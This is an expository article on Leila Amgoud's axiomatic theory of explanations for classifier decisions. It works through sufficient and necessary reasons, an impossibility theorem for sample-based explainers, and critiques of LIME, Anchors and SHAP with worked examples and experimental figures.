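# Leila Amgoud on what formal explanations of AI decisions can and cannot guarantee

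## Amgoud's method, and what can be guaranteed when every input can be examined

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science concerned with giving people reasons for the decisions of automated systems. Much of it deals with classifiers, which are functions that put every case into exactly one class, such as "accept" or "reject" for a loan application. Leila Amgoud, a computer scientist in Toulouse, works on the theory of such explanations. She states properties that a good explanation should have, then proves which of them can hold together and what kind of explanation results when they do.

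Amgoud is a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and works at IRIT, the Toulouse computer science institute. Her own page lists her as IRIT's deputy director since January 2021, and Amgoud and Cooper (2026), *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, gives the same affiliation. She also held a chair from 2019 to 2023 at ANITI, Toulouse's institute for artificial intelligence, according to the CV *Leila Amgoud* (ANITI, 2023). She came to explanations from formal argumentation, the mathematical study of how to weigh conflicting arguments and decide which to accept. Researchers in that field routinely compare methods by listing principles and checking which ones each method satisfies, and she probably brought this practice to her work on explanations.

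Amgoud's case for theory starts from the limits of metrics. Some explanation tools had scored well on a set of metrics, but in 2019 Nina Narodytska and colleagues found counter-intuitive results from LIME and Anchors, two popular tools that explain a decision by querying the classifier on a generated sample of cases. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022) conclude that the existing metrics are not enough to judge an explainer, compare two of them or guide the design of a new one. This seems right, because a metric summarises only the cases someone tested, and a tool that scores well can still give a false explanation in the next case. A proof can rule that out if its assumptions hold.

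### A small classifier

Amgoud and Ben-Naim illustrate their definitions with a college admission example, which they borrow from Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth. The college records four yes-or-no features of each applicant: whether she passed the entrance exam (E), whether this is her first attempt at entrance (F), whether she has work experience (W), and whether her grade average is good enough (GPA). It decides by five rules:

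- If E=1 and F=0, admit.
- If E=1, F=1 and W=1, admit.
- If E=1, F=1, W=0 and GPA=1, admit.
- If E=1, F=1, W=0 and GPA=0, deny.
- If E=0, deny.

A literal is one feature with one value, such as E=1. An instance is an applicant with a value for each of the four features. The feature space is the set of all possible instances, here 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, whether or not anyone like that has ever applied. The rules admit seven of the sixteen and deny nine. An explainer is a function that takes a classifier and a class (or a single decision) and returns a set of explanations. Each explanation is a set of literals, which the 2022 paper calls a reason. The paper deals with explaining classes, which here means explaining why the classifier ever assigns Admit. To explain one applicant's result, one can then look for the reasons for her class whose literals all appear in her application.

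Amgoud's method relies heavily on two relations between a literal and a class. A literal is relevant to a class if, for at least one instance of the class, changing that one feature moves the instance to another class. GPA=1 is relevant to Admit because an applicant with E=1, F=1 and W=0 gets in only with good grades. A literal is core to a class if every instance of the class contains it. E=1 is core to Admit because nobody gets in without the exam, but GPA=1 is not core because work experience can substitute for good grades.

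### The axioms

Amgoud first states each desirable property, or axiom, as an exact condition on explainers. She then proves which groups of axioms an explainer can satisfy together and which it cannot. For a group that can be satisfied, she looks for a representation theorem, a proof that the explainers satisfying those axioms are exactly the explainers of a certain kind. Axioms in this sense need not be self-evident, and a useful explainer may well violate several. An explainer satisfies an axiom only if it does so for every classifier, so failing for one classifier is enough to violate it.

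The 2022 paper has ten of them.

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Success | Every class gets at least one reason. |
| Explainability | No reason is the empty set. (Later papers call this Non-Triviality.) |
| Irreducibility | Drop any literal from a reason, and what remains fits some instance of another class. |
| Feasibility | Every reason is part of some instance of its class. |
| Representativity | Every instance of the class contains at least one reason. |
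| Relevance | Reasons contain only relevant literals. |
| Coreness | Reasons contain only core literals. |
| Exhaustivity | Every relevant literal appears in some reason. |
| Completeness | Every core literal appears in some reason. |
| Coherence | A reason for one class and a reason for another always disagree on the value of some feature. |

Much of Amgoud's later work depends on coherence. Suppose an explainer gives A=1 as a reason for acceptance and B=1 as a reason for rejection. The two reasons do not assign different values to the same feature, so the feature space contains an instance with both A=1 and B=1. The classifier assigns that instance only one class, so at least one of the reasons is wrong. This can be established from the explanations alone, without finding the instance.

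### What four axioms guarantee

A sufficient reason for a class is a set of literals such that every instance containing it belongs to the class. It is minimal if removing any literal breaks that guarantee. Other authors call minimal sufficient reasons prime implicants or abductive explanations. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's main positive theorem is that an explainer satisfies Irreducibility, Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence, four of the ten axioms, if and only if it returns all the minimal sufficient reasons of each class.

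Most of the argument is short. Let L be a reason for Admit given by an explainer that obeys the four axioms. Suppose some instance contains L but gets Deny. By Representativity, that instance also contains a reason for Deny. But by Coherence, a reason for Admit and a reason for Deny cannot fit the same instance, so no such instance exists and L is sufficient. Feasibility rules out self-contradictory sets such as {E=0, E=1}, which would otherwise pass this test because they fit no instance. By Irreducibility, dropping any literal from L leaves a set that fits an instance of another class, so L is minimal.

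Conversely, the explainer that returns all minimal sufficient reasons satisfies all four axioms. A complete instance is a sufficient reason for its own class, because no other instance contains it. Deleting its literals one at a time, for as long as the rest remain sufficient, leaves a minimal reason, so every instance contains at least one. Coherence holds because an instance containing sufficient reasons for two classes would have to belong to both. According to Amgoud and Ben-Naim, this explainer satisfies nine of the ten axioms and fails only Coreness.

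The "if and only if" is slightly too strong. For example, a classifier with three binary features might accept when a=1 and b=1, or when a=0 and c=1, and reject otherwise. Acceptance then has three minimal sufficient reasons: {a=1, b=1}, {a=0, c=1} and {b=1, c=1}. The third is sufficient because, when b=1 and c=1, the classifier accepts whatever the value of a. An explainer that leaves out {b=1, c=1} still satisfies the four axioms, and every accepted instance still contains one of the other two reasons. Adding Exhaustivity does not rule this explainer out, because every relevant literal still appears somewhere. So the axioms guarantee that each reason given is a minimal sufficient one and that every instance has at least one, but not that the list of reasons is complete.

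The gap matters in practice. Someone with a=1, b=1 and c=1 would be told that the classifier accepted her because of a and b. She would learn only from the missing reason that a made no difference in her case. If a stood for nationality or sex, she would want that reason most. Amgoud and Ben-Naim do not discuss the case, and it is easy to repair by requiring all minimal reasons outright. Without that requirement, an institution could satisfy all four axioms and still choose which true reasons to disclose.

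### The admission example worked through

Amgoud and Ben-Naim write that the reasons for Admit correspond to the conditions of the three admitting rules, and likewise for Deny. But several reasons are shorter when computed directly from the definition. The second rule requires E=1, F=1 and W=1, but F=1 is unnecessary. The second rule admits an applicant with E=1 and W=1 if she is on her first attempt, and the first rule admits her if she is not, so {E=1, W=1} is already sufficient. The same reasoning removes both F=1 and W=0 from the third rule. It also removes E=1 from the first denying rule, because an applicant with F=1, W=0 and GPA=0 is denied whether or not she passed the exam.

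That leaves three minimal reasons for Admit ({E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1} and {E=1, GPA=1}) and two for Deny ({E=0} and {F=1, W=0, GPA=0}). The omission described above cannot arise here, because each of the five reasons covers some applicant that no other reason covers.

The literals that dropped out were in the rules only to keep the rules from overlapping. They reflect how the college wrote down its procedure, and would mislead an applicant who took them as grounds for her admission. Minimal reasons are not directly visible even in a classifier that anyone can read line by line. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) make the same point about decision trees in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, noting that the path from the root to a leaf is often redundant as an explanation.

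Coherence is easy to check by hand because there are only six pairs of a reason for Admit and a reason for Deny. {E=0} conflicts with all three reasons for Admit on the exam. {F=1, W=0, GPA=0} conflicts with {E=1, F=0} on F, with {E=1, W=1} on W, and with {E=1, GPA=1} on GPA. So no applicant, past or future, can match both a reason for admission and a reason for denial.

### Necessary reasons, and why they can run out

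A necessary reason for a class is a set of literals that every instance of the class contains, so without it the classifier would have decided differently. {E=1} is necessary for Admit but not sufficient, since an applicant with E=1, F=1, W=0 and GPA=0 passes the exam and is still not admitted. The necessary reasons for a class are exactly the subsets of its core literals. Some classes have no core literals, and therefore no non-empty necessary reasons.

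Deny has no core literal, because no literal belongs to every denied instance. The college denies both the applicant with E=0, F=0, W=1, GPA=1 and the applicant with E=1, F=1, W=0, GPA=0, and these two have no literal in common. This one class is enough to show that Success, Explainability and Coreness cannot all hold. Under Coreness, a reason can contain only core literals, so the only permissible reason for Deny is the empty set. Returning the empty set violates Explainability, and returning no reason violates Success.

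Amgoud and Ben-Naim define explainers on both sides of this conflict.

| What the explainer returns | For Admit | For Deny |
|---|---|---|
| All minimal sufficient reasons | {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1}, {E=1, GPA=1} | {E=0}, {F=1, W=0, GPA=0} |
| Smallest non-empty necessary reasons | {E=1} | nothing |
| The largest necessary reason | {E=1} | the empty set |

A denied applicant who asks what was indispensable to her denial gets either no explanation or an empty one. The same is true for any class that contains two instances with nothing in common, as refusals often do, because there tend to be several unrelated ways to fail. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) extend this impossibility to counterfactual explanations. Coreness also conflicts with Exhaustivity. GPA=1 is relevant to Admit but not core, so Exhaustivity requires it to appear in the explanation and Coreness prohibits it.

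The axioms make explicit the trade-off between sufficient and necessary reasons. Sufficient reasons provide an explanation for every class and every instance, and explanations of different classes never conflict. Each literal in a necessary reason is indispensable, but some classes have no informative explanation of this kind.

### What the guarantee costs

All of this assumes that the explainer can consult the whole feature space. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call that assumption reasonable for quite simple classifiers such as decision trees. With sixteen applicants, checking {E=1, W=1} is trivial, because one only has to run the classifier on the four instances that contain it. But the number of instances to check grows rapidly with the number of features. With 100 binary features, a reason that fixes five of them leaves 95 free, so about 4 × 10²⁸ instances contain it. Checking them all at a billion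 queries a second would take more than a trillion years.

How much better one can do depends on what one knows about the classifier. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, recall that if the classifier is given as an explicit function that a computer can evaluate quickly, testing whether a set of literals is a sufficient reason is co-NP-complete. A wrong explanation is easy to expose once someone has found a counterexample, an instance that contains the literals but gets another class. Confirming a right explanation means ruling out every possible counterexample, and no algorithm can do that efficiently for all classifiers unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes a polynomial number of calls to a solver for logical satisfiability problems.

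These are worst-case results, and particular models can be easier to explain. Amgoud and colleagues point to some families of models that allow exact explanations in polynomial time, and to others that good solvers can handle in practice. They wrote in 2024 that formally correct explanation had succeeded only on relatively small neural networks.

Explanations are harder to test when the classifier is a black box that one can query but not inspect. A solver then has no formula to work on, and Cooper and Amgoud state that exhaustive search over the feature space is the only way to test an explanation. The same applies to a deep network too large to write down realistically as a function.

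Checking a proposed reason against a sample takes far less computation than checking it against the whole feature space. With m sampled instances and n features, comparing each instance with the reason takes time proportional to mn, whatever the classifier. For 10,000 instances and 100 features, that is about a million comparisons. To find a minimal reason, one starts from the complete instance, tries deleting each literal in turn, and keeps the deletion if no sampled instance of another class fits what remains. This takes time proportional to mn², which an ordinary laptop can handle. However, the resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers only the sampled instances.

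### When some inputs cannot occur

The theory so far also treats every combination of feature values as a genuine case. Amgoud and Ben-Naim explicitly assume that all instances are reasonable. But real features constrain one another. In Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a pregnant person is necessarily a woman, and if it rains, the road is wet. A feature space that allows every combination of values therefore includes impossible cases, such as rain on a dry road.

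If every conceivable instance containing a set of literals gets the class, then every possible one does too, so including impossible instances does not make a sufficient reason false. It can make the reason longer than necessary, because some literals may be there only to exclude cases that never arise. Earlier authors addressed this by deleting the impossible instances and checking the rest, but Cooper and Amgoud show that this creates new problems.

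One problem is superfluous explanations. A café might open its terrace whenever it is not raining, regardless of the state of the road. On a dry day, "no rain" is a sufficient reason for opening. So is "dry road", because no possible instance has both a dry road and rain. The second explanation is logically correct, but it names a feature that plays no part in the decision.

Another is redundancy. Suppose a classifier returns yes for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both minimal sufficient reasons, but the second adds nothing because whatever holds for all women holds for pregnant women. The number of redundant reasons can be very large. Take a classifier with 21 binary features whose output depends only on the last one, and suppose the last feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are. For the instance in which every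 feature is 1, any ten of those twenty form a minimal sufficient reason. There are 184,756 such sets, in addition to the last feature alone, which is the reason that describes what the classifier actually does.

Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing explanations by coverage, the set of possible instances that an explanation fits. They keep a sufficient reason only if no other sufficient reason for the same decision covers everything it covers and more. "No rain" covers both dry and wet roads, so it displaces "dry road". Likewise, "woman" displaces "pregnant". In the example with 21 features, only one explanation remains, the last feature on its own. They also adjust coherence to require only that no possible instance contains reasons for two classes. "Dry road" can then be a reason to open the terrace and "rain" a reason to close it, because no possible instance has both.

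Coverage cannot distinguish between two features that always vary together. Explanations that differ only in which of the two they mention cover exactly the same instances. The strictest of the paper's three definitions, the preferred one, keeps just one of these explanations regardless of which feature the classifier uses, so it could keep the one that mentions the unused feature. An applicant therefore cannot learn from this definition whether a protected characteristic counted against her or only something that always accompanies it.

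The comparison also requires more computation. To confirm that an explanation passes, one must show that for every rival with wider coverage, there is a possible instance on which the rival fails. This structure puts the test in the class Π₂ᵖ, and Cooper and Amgoud prove it complete for that class, which theorists believe is strictly harder than co-NP. On a sample, the test is again polynomial, with time proportional to m²n. For the 10,000 instances and 100 features above, that is up to ten billion steps, against a million for the plain check.

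Cooper and Amgoud assume the list of constraints is given and leave learning it from data to future work. If a constraint is missing, some impossible instances stay in, so the explanations may be longer than necessary, but they remain true. A wrong constraint is more harmful because it removes cases that do occur, and an explanation that passed every check may fail for one of those cases.

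## Why a sample cannot give short, consistent explanations of every decision

Checking a reason against a sample takes little computation, but reasons that pass the check can contradict one another. Amgoud (2021), in the talk *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers*, illustrates this with a sample of seven days and a classifier that predicts whether a person will go hiking.

| Day | Vacation | Concert | Meeting | Exhibition | Hike |
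|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

On every day in the sample without a vacation, the classifier predicts no hike, so "no vacation" is a minimal sufficient reason for not hiking. On every day in the sample without a meeting, it predicts a hike, so "no meeting" is a minimal sufficient reason for hiking. But a day with neither a vacation nor a meeting fits both explanations, so at least one of them is false. The sample cannot show which, because each of its seven days has either a vacation or a meeting but not both. A classifier that used only vacations would make the same predictions on those days as one that used only meetings.

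The conflict matters only if a day that fits both explanations can occur. Amgoud and Lorini (2022) return to the example in *Explaining Explanation* and consider the two explanations alongside the rule that a day without a vacation has a meeting. If that rule always holds, no such day is possible. The seven days are consistent with the rule but cannot show that it always holds.

An explanation drawn from a sample can also fail when the sample grows. Day 5 had a concert and no exhibition, a combination that appears nowhere else in the table, so "concert and no exhibition" also counts as a minimal sufficient reason for not hiking. Amgoud then adds an eighth day, with a vacation, a concert, no meeting and no exhibition, on which the classifier predicts a hike. The explanation no longer holds, although neither day 5 nor the classifier has changed. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when new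 information can overturn a conclusion already drawn, and *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions* (Amgoud, 2021) shows that explaining from a sample is non-monotonic. A bank that explains refusals from its past files could therefore give an applicant a reason and later find a counterexample to it.

The eighth day does not settle the original conflict, because vacation and meeting are opposites on that day too. *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) resolves some inconsistencies by specificity, which usually means letting a more specific explanation override a more general one. That would not help here, because neither "no vacation" nor "no meeting" is more specific than the other.

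### The impossibility theorem

An explainer could avoid the hiking conflict by explaining every hike by "vacation" and every other day by "no vacation". Each day then has a short explanation, and no two explanations for different predictions can fit the same day. Amgoud's 2021 talk includes this option and the equivalent one for meetings. But the theorem shows that no method can give short, consistent explanations for every classifier and every sample.

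Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility now apply to explanations of single decisions in a sample. Success requires an explanation for every sampled instance, and Feasibility requires that explanation to consist of the instance's own literals. Irreducibility requires that dropping any literal from an explanation leaves a set that fits some sampled instance of another class. Coherence still covers every instance, sampled or not.

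Amgoud and Lorini stated a version of the result in their March 2022 talk. In *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023) proved that an explainer choosing among the minimal sufficient reasons of a sample cannot guarantee both Success and Coherence. Amgoud and colleagues generalised this in 2024. They no longer had to assume that explanations are minimal sufficient reasons, because the four axioms imply it.

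Their proof needs only two binary features, f and g, and three sampled instances:

| f | g | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

If an explainer satisfies all four axioms, each of its explanations must hold throughout the sample, a property Amgoud and colleagues call Validity. The argument is the same one that showed reasons are sufficient over the whole feature space, except that it uses Success and Feasibility instead of Representativity.

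The candidate explanations of the instance (0,1) are the empty set, {f=0}, {g=1} and {f=0, g=1}. Validity excludes the empty set, which fits every instance, and {f=0}, which also fits (0,0), an instance of a different class. Irreducibility excludes {f=0, g=1}, because {g=1} alone already fits no sampled instance of another class. Only {g=1} remains, and Success requires the explainer to return it. By the same argument, the only possible explanation of (1,0) is {f=1}. But {g=1} and {f=1} both fit the unsampled instance (1,1) and explain different classes, which violates Coherence. If the classifier puts (1,1) in class 0 or 1, one of the two explanations is false, and if it puts (1,1) in class 2, both are.

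Without the instance (0,0), the explainer could use {f=0} and {f=1}, just as the hiking explainer used vacations. Size is not the problem, since the sample covers three quarters of the feature space.

The proof uses three classes, but the same conflict can arise with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a sample contains four applicants described by binary features a, b and c, and the classifier accepts (1,0,0) and (0,0,1) but refuses (0,0,0) and (0,1,1). Any part of (1,0,0) that leaves out a=1 also fits the refused applicant (0,0,0), so the only irreducible explanation of that acceptance is {a=1}. Any part of (0,1,1) that leaves out b=1 also fits the accepted applicant (0,0,1), so the only irreducible explanation of that refusal is {b=1}. A new applicant with both a=1 and b=1 would match an explanation for acceptance and an explanation for refusal.

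The four axioms conflict because they don't all apply to the same set of instances. Irreducibility requires the explainer to drop any literal that no sampled case shows to be necessary, but Coherence may require keeping it to separate cases outside the sample. The conflict disappears when the sample is the whole feature space, because the axioms then apply to the same instances.

Coherence also does not guarantee that explanations are true, even though Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier use "correctness" as another name for it. If the classifier uses only meetings, an explainer that mentions only vacations is still coherent, because its explanations, such as "no vacation", are false but never contradict each other. A violation of Coherence does prove that something is wrong, provided the explanations are meant to hold without exception and the disputed input can occur.

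Amgoud and colleagues find four other minimal sets of incompatible axioms. Feasibility and Coherence conflict with Completeness, which requires the explainer to return every reason that holds in the sample, including contradictory ones. An explainer also cannot return only minimal reasons if it must return every reason that holds in the whole feature space, because adding a literal to a sufficient reason gives a longer one that is also sufficient.

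The last two conflicts arise when the sample grows. Suppose it contains only (0,0) in class 0 and (0,1) in class 1. The only valid and irreducible explanation of (0,0) is {g=0}. Adding (1,0) in class 1 makes that explanation invalid and leaves only {f=0, g=0}, which Irreducibility had excluded before. So an explainer that always gives valid, irreducible explanations must sometimes withdraw old ones and sometimes introduce new ones. Amgoud and colleagues prove that there are no other minimal conflicts among the sets of their ten axioms that include Feasibility and Validity.

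### LIME and Anchors

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. To explain one decision, LIME generates variations of the instance and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The user sees the linear model's coefficients, which indicate how strongly, and in which direction, each feature pushes the decision near that instance. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, note that many explainers similarly perturb an instance and then build an interpretable account.

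Anchors, which the same three researchers published in 2018, explains a prediction with a rule. If a classifier predicts that someone earns over $50,000, the rule might be "white and male". A rule's precision is the proportion of cases matching it that get the same prediction. Anchors estimates precision from generated cases and looks for a rule whose precision is at least a threshold τ, commonly 0.95, so it explicitly allows exceptions.

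Amgoud has argued since 2021 that both tools can return incorrect explanations, because reasons built from a sample can violate Coherence. As evidence, the 2023 and 2024 papers cite an experiment from *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019). Narodytska and colleagues trained small neural networks with binary weights on data about income, lending and reoffending. They translated each network into a logical formula, which let them estimate an anchor's true precision by counting the inputs that match it. They did this for 300 randomly chosen inputs per dataset.

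Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The counts differed from the reported precision by an average of 0.13 on lending, 0.25 on reoffending and 0.34 on income. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the anchor, the average gaps fell to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than Amgoud's. It tested Anchors but not LIME, and it measured precision, not conflicts between explanations. It also gave every combination of feature values equal weight, whereas Anchors estimates precision on the cases it generates. An anchor can have a precision of 0.99 on plausible people and a much lower precision across all possible combinations of feature values.

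A companion study, *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), provides better evidence about LIME. It tested both tools on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. A logical solver searched the entire feature space for a counterexample to each explanation. The table gives the percentage of explanations that had one.

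| Dataset | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% |

These figures are so high partly because an explanation fails if it has even one counterexample anywhere. Ignatiev and colleagues say this is unsurprising for tools that explore only the neighbourhood of an instance. Some of the counterexamples may also be impossible inputs. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports a similar test that used background knowledge extracted from the data to rule out some counterexamples. Correctness was then mostly above 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME, and above 80% for SHAP.

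Amgoud's model treats both tools as if they returned minimal sufficient reasons. This describes LIME poorly, because its list of weights does not imply that any set of features guarantees the decision. Coherence cannot apply until someone turns the weights into a rule. Ignatiev and colleagues did so by having LIME produce an explanation of the same size as a known minimal sufficient reason, so the failures they found are failures of the weights when read as a rule. That reading is natural, though, since someone who sees "low income" at the top of a list of reasons for a refusal will probably take it as the reason.

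Anchors does return rules, and the charge that it violates Coherence is correct, even though Amgoud's model is too strict. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a classifier of zoo animals labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchors explains this by "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset also fits that description, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. Any explanation Anchors gives for the toad will use the toad's own features, so the toad will fit both explanations, even though they are for different labels. Any tool that explains every case with the case's own features and allows exceptions within its sample violates Coherence in this way.

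An anchor can meet its own standard even if it contradicts another anchor. Two anchors for different classes can both reach 95% precision and still match some of the same inputs, provided the overlap is small. Every input in the overlap is an exception to at least one of them, so if both precisions refer to the same population, the overlap is at most 5% of the two rules' match counts added together. The best reply to Amgoud is that an anchor is meant to be a rule that usually holds, which is compatible with a few contradictions.

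The reply works only if the stated precision is right for the population the user cares about, and the counts by Narodytska and colleagues show that this needs checking. It also offers little to a person who falls in the overlap. A rule with 95% precision may be good enough for a developer who wants a rough picture of a model, but an applicant cannot be sure from it that the features in the rule settled her case.

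### SHAP and the dispute over Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, scores each feature's contribution to a model's output. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team earns among its members. Here the members are the n features. For any set S of features, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the values they have in the instance and the rest vary. The score of feature i is

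φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time in random order, and averaging how much the expected output changes when feature i is revealed.

Amgoud's impossibility papers of 2023 and 2024 name LIME and Anchors, but neither they nor the 2021 and 2022 talks discuss SHAP. Coherence does not apply directly to SHAP because SHAP, like LIME, returns numbers. SHAP has its own axioms. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and its average, interchangeable features must get equal scores, and a feature that never changes v must get zero. The last axiom is linearity, which means that if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's score must be the sum of its scores for those functions. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these axioms,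 a result that *Null importance* (2026) also restates.

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang proved that scores satisfying all these axioms can still mislead. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two binary features. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. The scores must explain the output when both features are 1.

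The first feature alone guarantees the output, so {first=1} is the only minimal sufficient reason. But the first feature's Shapley score is zero. The average output over all four inputs is 3/4, and revealing the first feature raises the expected output to 1, a change of +1/4. If the second feature is already known, the expected output is 5/4, and revealing the first lowers it to 1, a change of −1/4. The two changes cancel. The second feature gets a score of 1/4, even though it makes no difference once the first is 1.

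*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for every even number of features from four up, there is a yes-or-no function for which a relevant feature has a SHAP score of zero and an irrelevant one has a non-zero score. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model with the same defect. Both results concern exact scores, so better estimates would not remove the problem.

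Whether such scores are wrong depends on what they are meant to measure. Létoffé and colleagues call a scoring method misleading unless it gives zero to exactly the features that appear in no minimal sufficient reason. Shapley's axioms do not require this. For a linear model, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the SHAP score of a feature as its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average value. An applicant with average income would therefore get a score of zero for income, however much the model relies on it. The zero makes sense as a measure of how far income moved her result away from the average, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that income was irrelevant.

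The critics now stop short of rejecting Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) attribute the fault to the choice of v. They replace the average output with a function that is 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of responsibility measures for database queries, takes up the same criticism and proposes other measures that might address it.

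Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores, on 11 datasets. They measured how closely the two agreed on the five most important features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which overstates the result, since agreement was at least 0.5 on three of the datasets. The comparison also cannot show which ranking is better unless the reader already accepts their definition of relevance.

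Some of SHAP's errors can be identified without such a definition. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), an average of 47% of the input features that SHAP marked as relevant had zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they could not affect the output through that layer. If the inputs vary independently, the exact SHAP scores of these features would be zero, so SHAP probably marked them as relevant because of estimation errors.

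SHAP is still very widely used, and Létoffé and colleagues cite a count of more than 34,000 citations for the original paper by May 2025. They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with it. Their replacement, nuSHAP, has a weakness that Amgoud's theorem helps explain. For complex models, it uses only a sample to test whether a set of features is a sufficient reason. In the three-instance sample from the proof, {g=1} is sufficient for the class of (0,1), so g scores 1 and f scores 0. If someone then observes (1,1) and the classifier puts it in class 2, neither feature is sufficient alone and each scores 1/2, so nuSHAP had given f a score of zero even though the decision depended on it.

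## What each way out of the conflict gives up

Because of the impossibility theorem, an explainer that works from samples must give up at least one desirable property. Amgoud and her co-authors have tried giving up Success, which leaves some decisions unexplained, and giving up Irreducibility, which lets explanations include literals that no sampled case shows to be necessary. Other researchers keep explanations short and accept contradictions between them.

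### Leaving some decisions unexplained

The explainers that give up Success come straight out of Amgoud's background in formal argumentation. Amgoud proposed the most cautious one in 2021, and Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier built a family around it in 2023. They treat each minimal sufficient reason in the sample as an argument for a class. Two arguments attack each other if they support different classes and some possible instance fits both. The seven hiking days yield five arguments:

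| Reason | Prediction | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| no vacation | no hike | "no meeting" |
| meeting | no hike | "vacation" |
| concert and no exhibition | no hike | "vacation", "no meeting" |
| vacation | hike | "meeting", "concert and no exhibition" |
| no meeting | hike | "no vacation", "concert and no exhibition" |

The next step is to find the stable extensions. These are sets of arguments that do not attack each other but do attack every argument outside the set. Attacks here are always mutual, so a stable extension is simply a conflict-free set that has no room for another argument. Amgoud finds four of them on the hiking days:

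- all three reasons for not hiking
- "no vacation" and "vacation"
- "meeting" and "no meeting"
- "vacation" and "no meeting"

The explainer then selects some of the extensions and keeps only the arguments that appear in every selected extension. It explains each instance with the remaining arguments that fit the instance and support its class. These arguments belong to a common extension, so they cannot conflict, and Coherence holds. The most cautious version selects every extension, which amounts to discarding any argument that has an attacker. All five hiking arguments have attackers, so this version explains none of the seven days.

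Selecting fewer extensions can keep more arguments. One variant selects the extensions with the most arguments. In the hiking example, this is the set of three reasons for not hiking, so the variant explains all four days without a hike and none of the three with one. Another variant selects the extensions that cover the most instances. The extension containing "no vacation" and "vacation" covers all seven days, and so does the one containing "meeting" and "no meeting". These two extensions have no argument in common, so this variant explains nothing, although either extension alone would explain every day.

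Ties also reduce the number of instances explained in the example that Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier use, which has seven instances and nine extensions. Three extensions each cover six instances, but the only argument they share explains two. Breaking the tie in favour of extensions that explain more classes raises the number to five. An explainer that used just one of the three extensions would explain six and remain coherent, but the choice would be arbitrary, and a different choice would give some people different reasons.

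Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier ran two experiments on five datasets, two of them shortened. They built each dataset's whole feature space, shuffled it and kept part as the sample. The first experiment measured what percentage of the candidate reasons had no attacker. The second measured what percentage of instances each explainer could explain.

| Dataset | No attacker, half the space known | No attacker, 75% known | No attacker, 93.75% known | Instances explained, most arguments | Instances explained, most coverage |
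|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 0.52% | 7.78% | 50.48% | 40% | 14% |
| Diabetes | 1.01% | 13.18% | 60.36% | 60% | 36% |
| Lending | 0.85% | 13.76% | 66.66% | 48% | 42% |
| Titanic | 3.48% | 16.39% | 50.74% | 43% | 81% |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 0.04% | 2.84% | 38.96% | 48% | 96% |

When an eighth of the feature space was known, the share of reasons without an attacker rounded to zero on every dataset, and real samples usually cover far less than an eighth. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier caution that real cases may occupy only a small part of the feature space, in which case many of the conflicts concern inputs that never occur.

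The most cautious explainer explained no instance on any dataset, and neither did a variant that selects the extensions explaining the most classes. These datasets have only two classes, so the variant selects every extension with at least one reason for each class, and the selected extensions had too little in common to explain any instance.

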